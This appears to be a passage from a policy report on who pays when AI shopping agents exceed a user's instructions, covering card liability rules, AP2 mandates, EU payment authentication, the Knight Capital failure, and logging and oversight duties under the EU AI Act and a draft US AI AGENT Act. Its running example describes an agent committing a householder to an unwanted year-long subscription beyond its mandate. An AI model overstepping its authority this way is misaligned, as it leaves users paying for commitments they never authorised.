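Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law decides whether the agent had that authority. The shop may win if the householder's earlier orders gave it reason to trust the agent, but her case is stronger if she has never dealt with the shop.

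Courts have tended to rule against cardholders who lend their cards. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had let a business associate charge up to $500 to his card, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the use was authorised and that the cardholder owed the full amount. If judges treat AI agents in the same way, a spending limit that exists only in the agent's instructions will give the cardholder little protection against the card company.

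A cardholder can also dispute a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to supply. She generally has to do so in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. This doesn't help with the detergent subscription, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

The card networks' rules go further than the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the networks' "zero liability" policies protect cardholders from unauthorised transactions, subject to conditions. The bank that issued the card usually refunds the cardholder first. It can then recover the money from the shop through a *chargeback*, unless the shop produces enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

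Mandates could matter most when a purchase is disputed. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 within Google's wider shopping protocol, states that the checkout mandate is meant to protect the business. A signed mandate that covers the order gives the shop strong evidence against a chargeback. But if the order broke a limit that the shop should have checked, the mandate supports the customer. Without a mandate, the parties may argue about the wrong issue. FBT Gibbons points out that shops' fraud systems look for stolen cards and hijacked accounts, not for a genuine agent that exceeded its instructions.

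### Who ends up paying

Banks tend to hold customers responsible for purchases made by an agent they authorised, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026). The article advises readers to check their bank's terms on authorised agents and third-party providers. Its main source is the head of Nametag, an identity verification company, who has a commercial interest in more frequent identity checks. Kiplinger also reports that American Express is currently the only card provider to offer protection against incorrect AI purchases.

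If the bank refunds the customer, the shop or the agent's provider bears the loss, and their contract may determine which. Goodwin notes that large shops can make the provider accept the risk, but small shops usually lack the bargaining power. According to The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, the card networks have not resolved the question.

Providers also have a legal reason to keep approval steps, which give users a chance to correct errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that terms of service can't remove a user's right, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, to undo a mistaken transaction if she had no chance to correct the error. The householder might use this right if she tapped "6" instead of "1" in the provider's app, but probably not if the agent misunderstood her.

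Wagman proposes deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could have prevented it most easily. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that had not adopted chip cards pay for certain kinds of fraud. With agents, the provider would often bear the loss, because it can fix a misreading once for all its customers. But when an instruction is vague, the user can often prevent the mistake more easily by adding a sentence.

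### Payment authentication in Europe

EU law defines approval more strictly. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Most online payments also require *strong customer authentication*, meaning at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. *Dynamic linking* ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee.

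Authenticating a specific amount works when the user is present, because she sees the finished basket. If the agent will buy next month, the amount isn't known yet. Some exceptions in the rules might fit. A user who authenticates the first payment need not authenticate later ones of the same amount to the same payee, but the householder's order varies from month to month. She could add the shop to her bank's list of trusted payees, if the bank offers one, or authenticate an agreement that lets the shop collect payments later.

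The advantage of the last option is that she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the shop collects more than she could reasonably have expected. A $140 charge for a $60 order might well qualify, depending on her past spending and the terms of the agreement. When a customer denies authorising a payment, EU law also puts the burden of proof on the payment provider, and a record that someone used her card or phone is not necessarily enough. But if she was grossly negligent with her passwords or codes, for example by giving them to a dubious agent, she may have to bear the whole loss.

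Retailers need evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises them to add provisions on authority, ratification and liability to their terms for purchases by AI agents, because an agent's authority may be hard to establish afterwards.

### What the banks could see in autumn 2026

Banks are the first to decide many of these disputes, and in autumn 2026 they said they lacked the information to do so. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The coalition also feared the technology would outpace consumer protection.

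At a November conference run by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a panel discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An agent sent to buy one thing might also have access to money in the account that it doesn't need. An enforcement lawyer from New York argued that when an agent goes beyond its instructions, the company that provides it should pay. That seems fair when the agent breaks a limit the user signed, but it is harder to apply to Wagman's holiday, where the provider and the user could disagree about what the instructions were.

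AP2 would only partly fill the gap in what banks can see. The payment mandate can reach the card network and the credential provider, so they could check the limits on amounts and payees. But the goods are listed in the checkout mandate, which the shop and the agent hold. A bank that wants to know whether the householder permitted lavender detergent has to get that document from one side of the dispute. AP2's designers say automatic retrieval would be very useful but have left it out of the current version.

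### Three settings for the household goods

The householder can compare three ways to set up her monthly order of about $60. In this example, systems outside the agent enforce the first two, and her credit card has a $5,000 limit.

| Setting | What she sees | The most she can lose | Her position in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every basket | The goods, price and shop before each purchase, and the other terms if the screen shows them | Whatever she approves | Weak if the screen was accurate, because she approved that basket; better if it hid a term |
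| $80 monthly limit and two approved shops | The limits in advance, and the receipts if she reads them | $80 a month in payments, plus anything she still owes under a contract | Weak for purchases within the limits; strong if a company ignored them |
| Open access to her card | Card notifications and statements | $5,000, and more if she pays the bill without reading it | Weak at her usual shops, and uncertain at new ones |

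Open access offers little advantage for a $60 order, since the other settings save nearly as much work. The choice between approval and the monthly limit is closer. A limit caps what leaves her account, but she may still owe more than that. If the agent signs her up for $96 of detergent and the limit later blocks a delivery charge, the shop may still claim the money.

For ordinary orders, the monthly limit seems better, because the whole order costs less than the $83 loss that justified a 50-cent review in the earlier example. A review is easier to justify for exceptions such as a subscription or a new shop. Suppose that half of the subscriptions her agent proposes are unwanted. Even if she caught only 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, a review would be worth 50 cents whenever an unwanted subscription would lose her more than about $7. She should combine the monthly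 limit with an approval step for any purchase that continues beyond the month or comes from a shop not on her list.

She can get some of this protection without signed mandates. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance and setting up real-time alerts. A debit card gives her weaker grounds to dispute a purchase than a credit card does. But if the account holds only $80 and she has not agreed to an overdraft, the agent cannot spend much more than $80 before she adds money.

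## Regulation: limits and records required by law

The householder can choose whether to keep only $80 in her agent's account, but US securities brokers must set limits that stop orders automatically. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required this since 2011, because trading software can lose large sums before anyone reads a bank alert.

### Limits on trading software

The *market access rule*, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without checking their orders first. A broker must now set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its systems must check each order against these limits before sending it to the market. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. Both limits apply to totals, so a program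 can't evade them by splitting one huge order into thousands of small ones.

The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, though it may assign some of them to a customer that is itself a registered broker. A customer whose program malfunctions therefore can't raise its own limit. A payment provider that refuses any charge above $80 protects the householder in the same way.

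### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case against the firm, describes a failure in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the program's eight servers when a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched that code on. The old code no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked completed trades and had not retested the code.

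In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had received warnings before the market opened. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and an error in the old code. Nobody acted on these e-mails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read.

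Once trading began, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the orders kept going out, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

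An enforced limit would have stopped the orders while the engineers were still looking for the cause. Without one, Knight's staff had to notice the problem, understand it and decide to disconnect the program, and they had no written procedure for doing so. The e-mails arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened, so anyone who had acted on them could have prevented the whole loss, whereas a limit would only have capped it. A limit is still the better legal requirement, because it works when nobody is paying attention.

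Requiring a limit doesn't guarantee that a firm will have one. The rule had applied to Knight for a year. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if this program failed. In 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after another system traded on test data, and it had fixed that system without reviewing the rest. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

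The rule is meant to protect brokers, other traders and the financial system. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors paid more than they should have and some paid less. The rule does little for a customer who has given bad instructions. If her program orders the wrong company's shares but stays within her credit limit, the order can pass every check, much as the detergent subscription did.

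### Logs and overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, deciding who gets public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in certain products that must pass an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer would normally fall under Annex III. The employer is then the *deployer*, and the company that developed the agent is the *provider*.

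Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works in use. For the hiring agent, a useful log would presumably show which version of the software scored an application, what it read, what score it gave and whether anyone changed the result. The article doesn't list these items; it specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces.

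Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. This concern is justified, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But awareness is a weak remedy, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could satisfy the wording with a training course and never find out whether its overseers catch anything. It would learn far more by adding a few wrongly ranked applications to their work and checking whether they notice.

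The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers have a similar duty for the logs they control. Financial institutions can meet the separate duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules they already have.

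### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The householder's shopping agent is an AI system under the EU AI Act, which defines the term to cover machine-based systems that work with some independence from people. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* calls this definition broad. But buying detergent is not a high-risk use, and the householder is not a deployer because the act excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Most programming and customer service agents also fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a programming agent can delete a company's database.

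An agent can become high-risk if someone uses it for a different purpose. For example, if an employer uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, and its provider never intended it for hiring, the employer may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. But the act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks within a sensitive area, unless they profile people. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on where these boundaries lie, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

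The classification depends on what an agent could do to people's safety and rights, not on how much it can spend. A purchasing agent with a €10 million budget may not need a log under Article 12, while an agent that ranks a dozen applicants for a cleaning job needs one. That makes sense for a law about safety and rights, but it leaves the firm with the purchasing agent to protect itself.

None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III. An amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), moved it to 2 December 2027. The date for products under Annex I moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. An employer whose agent ranks applicants therefore doesn't yet have to keep the agent's logs under the act, although other laws may require some records.

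### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) is aimed at agents like the householder's. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes it as a way to give trusted agents access to major online platforms while requiring those agents to act in users' best interests. In the discussion draft that Warner released on 29 June, those platforms are ones with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Under the act, Amazon, which moved to block Meta's shopping agent, could shut out other companies' agents only for a reason the act allows, such as a security risk.

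The draft bill calls such an agent a *custodial user agent* and defines it as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for her "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It doesn't explain the four adjectives further, but for the monthly order they would plausibly mean that the shop knows it is dealing with an agent, that a record exists of what the householder permitted in January, that the permission covers household goods rather than her whole account, and that she can withdraw it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have to make withdrawal easy and ensure that the platform is told promptly. After that, the shop could hardly keep relying on the agent's apparent authority.

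The draft requires the agent to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and show them to her if she asks. The agent may not benefit itself at her expense or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It needs her specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) confirms that the bill as introduced also contains duties of this kind and that users can't waive them, so a provider could not remove them in its terms of service.

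These duties would cover the detergent subscription fairly well. A year's commitment probably goes beyond what the householder could reasonably expect from a monthly order, and the record would show when the agent accepted it. But she would have to ask for the record. A human assistant would have to tell her about the subscription. The draft does not expressly require this of the agent, although its general duty of care might. The draft also sets no spending limit and requires no approval step. The FTC could add limits on what agents may do in particular kinds of business.

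She also might not get her money back. She could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no express right to sue, and it attributes an agent's breaches to the provider only if they form "a pattern or practice". Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss from an unauthorised act. The draft would set up a working group of government agencies on harm from agents' mistakes, but the group's task is to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of consumers.

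The draft bill counts someone who runs an agent for her own use as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a platform's special interface. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser. An agent that signs in to a shop with the user's saved password might therefore avoid the interface, and perhaps the duties attached to it.

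### Standards, and records that don't connect

The draft bill leaves much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST would have 180 days to identify suitable open protocols, or to write model standards if none exist. These protocols or standards would cover limited permissions that can be withdrawn immediately, proof of an agent's identity, and auditable records.

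NIST has begun related work. According to Luitel's article in Fortune, NIST's concept paper of February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations, which control the systems that the agents use, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The householder's agent is in the postponed group, because it works for her but deals with a shop's systems.

Luitel's main criticism is that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies, so it might not settle the dispute over the shirt. NIST could close part of this gap with a standard for linked records, but only if companies use it. The bill also doesn't cover the small shops where disputes may be hardest to settle.

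The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Warner introduced it. He was its only sponsor, and it appears to have made no progress since. In a Tech Policy Press article about the June draft, law professor Ellen Goodman wrote that prerequisites such as secure and private dealings between agents and platforms were not yet in place.

### What each law would give a principal

| | Market access rule | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI AGENT Act, if passed |
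|---|---|---|---|
| What is mandatory | A hard limit that blocks orders | Automatic logs and a competent overseer | Real-time records and duties of loyalty and care |
| Who must be able to see what happened | The broker, and the SEC when it examines the broker | The overseer and, on request, the authorities | The user, on request |
| Whom it mainly protects | The broker, other traders and the market | People whose safety or rights are at stake | The user |
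| In force | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No |

If a fault made an agent repeat the same bad purchase forty times in an hour, a limit like a broker's would stop it at a set total, at any hour of the day. A competent overseer might stop it sooner, if she was watching. A right to the record would let the user discover all forty purchases only afterward, when she asked for it. The broker's limit is the most useful of the three for a principal who wants to be able to stop paying attention, but the law requires it only where a runaway program could endanger a market.

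The AI Act often protects someone other than the principal. When an agent ranks job applicants, the employer is the principal and has to arrange oversight and keep the logs. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the decision, but the act doesn't give her the logs. The AI AGENT Act would give the record to the principal, so it fits the householder's problem best, even though it sets no limit.

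A lawmaker could combine the two American approaches by requiring providers to offer a spending limit that the user sets and a payment company enforces. The cost should be modest, since payment tokens with a maximum amount already exist. Choosing a default limit would be harder, because one that suits a household's grocery shopping would be too low for booking a holiday.

### The privacy cost of mandatory logs

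Chan and colleagues object that an agent's records expose its user's private life. This objection is stronger when the law requires the records, because the user can't avoid them by choosing a provider that keeps fewer.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs of events that matter for risk and monitoring, not a copy of everything the system reads. Article 26 sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so an employer can't treat the AI Act as permission to keep every rejected applicant's details indefinitely. The employer still has to decide how much to record, and a cautious one will tend to record too much. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen warns that proving compliance may be impossible without robust logs.

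Warner's draft has more specific safeguards. The user can tell the agent to delete records. The agent may use the user's data only as far as the task reasonably requires, and it may not sell the data or use it for advertising or behavioural profiling. These limits seem to cover information about other people too, such as a friend whose e-mails the agent has read. But only the user can order a deletion, so the friend has no say in how long the agent keeps her information.

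Deleting records can also harm the user. If the householder erases an order for a pregnancy test, she may erase her proof that the agent bought five by mistake. The shop keeps its own record, so she loses evidence without gaining much privacy from the shop. Linked records would make disputes easier to settle but would expose more of her activity. Luitel acknowledges that even a random reference number can connect a person's activity across services, and proposes making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

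A sensible compromise would be to keep the record of a purchase longer than the rest of the log. The provider could keep the instruction, item, seller, price and terms until the time for a refund or dispute has passed, and delete the e-mails and web pages that the agent read much sooner. The user would lose some evidence of why the agent chose as it did, including evidence that might reveal steering based on wealth. That loss is small for household goods, but someone whose agent chooses her health insurance might want to keep everything.
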